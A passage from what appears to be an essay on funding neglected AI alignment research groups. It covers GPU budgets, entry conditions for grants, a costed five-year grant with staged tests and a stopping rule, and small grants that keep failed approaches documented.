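Some groups need equipment more than salaries, so a funder can rent GPUs for several groups to share. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour each, eight GPUs running all year would cost about $175,000, often less than the salary and overheads of one experienced researcher. Shared GPUs help only groups that already have experiments to run.

Giving a research group access to unreleased models takes little computing power but creates a security risk for the company that owns the models. The company could also withdraw access if the group embarrasses it. A government or large funder is better placed than a small group to get a written guarantee of access for the length of a grant.

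### Entry tests

In alignment, the most serious drawback of a minority grant may be that it takes researchers away from better work, because researchers are becoming scarcer relative to money. By the bulletin's figures, AI safety funding would more than triple in 2026, far faster than the number of technical researchers has been growing. Ten groups of three would use about 5% of the field's technical researchers. Recruiting from physics or neuroscience takes fewer people from other alignment work, although newcomers need help from experienced researchers.

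Being unfashionable is also no measure of merit, as cold fusion shows. A funder should therefore use an agenda's unpopularity only to decide which budget it competes for. To win money from that budget, a group could have to meet these conditions:

- It names the obstacle that has held its approach back, and at least one informed critic agrees that removing the obstacle would matter.
- It describes a result, possible within three years, that would impress that critic, and another that would make the group itself change its method.
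- Ordinary funders have turned it down or clearly would. The System Development Foundation applied a similar rule when it helped promising applicants to seek money elsewhere.

These conditions favour people who can get on with their critics, which some original researchers can't do. A funder could waive the requirement for a critic's agreement in a few cases, but should then expect more failures.

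### A five-year grant to a three-person group

Suppose three researchers think they can predict how often a neural network will fail on rare inputs by analysing its weights. Ordinary testing is bad at this because if a network fails on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of finding a failure. But if the network's input is 24 binary digits, the funder can try all 16.8 million possible inputs and learn the true failure rate.

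The grant might cost:

| Item | Each year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Three salaries, with overheads | $600,000 | $3 million |
| Computing | $75,000 | $375,000 |
| Travel and visitors | $45,000 | $225,000 |
| Outside checks and record-keeping | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $750,000 | $3.75 million |

The researchers may change their method whenever they like, as Hughes investigators could, but the test stays the same.

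- After one year, an outside reviewer checks that the group has written up its method and its failures. Poor results do not count against it.
- After two years, the group predicts the failure rates of five small networks. The funder publishes the results but takes no decision.
- After three years, a critic picks 20 new networks. The group's predictions compete with ordinary testing that uses the same amount of computing, and must be closer to the truth for at least 14 of the 20.
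- After four years, a group that has passed repeats the test on larger networks. It spends the fifth year writing up the work and applying to ordinary funders.

A method no better than ordinary testing would win about half the comparisons and pass by luck about 6% of the time. A method that wins 80% of comparisons on average would pass 91% of the time. Requiring 15 wins would reduce the chance of passing by luck to 2%, but it would also end the better method's funding one time in five.

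A group that fails gets six months of salaries ($300,000) to finish its records and find other work, which brings its total cost to $2.55 million. If a funder supports ten such groups and only one has a good method, the stopping rule lowers the expected cost from $37.5 million to about $27 million, but it carries a 9% chance of stopping the one good programme. If the faster forecasts of AI progress are right, the decisive test should come after one year instead of three.

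### Keeping a group and its records alive

In the 1960s, a three-year deadline would probably have ended work on training networks with several layers. Researchers pursuing purely theoretical alignment agendas could not offer a test like this at all. In such cases, a funder can pay for much less, such as one person to write up what the group has tried, keep its programs running and teach an occasional student. Twenty of these grants at $150,000 a year each would cost $3 million a year, or 2% of what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave out in 2025.

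Small grants might also help groups to win larger ones. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* compared applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, and found that early success made later funding more likely. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that British early-career awards had no significant effect on publications or citations, but a large effect on later research income. Neither result shows that the extra money went to the best people, and both concern conventional science.

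The records need to include failures. Critics of MIRI complain that it has not published detailed accounts of most of its failed approaches, so others can't check its conclusions or avoid its mistakes. The Austrian fund FWF says in its *1000 Ideas Evaluation* that it will ask about projects' obstacles, negative findings and changes of course. Researchers can answer such questions quickly while the work is fresh.

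A grant that requires so little can easily continue out of habit, and it may keep a good researcher from moving to something more useful. The funder could therefore end it after five years unless someone outside the group has used the records or asked to join the work. The records would stay available, as Mendel's paper did, at almost no cost.
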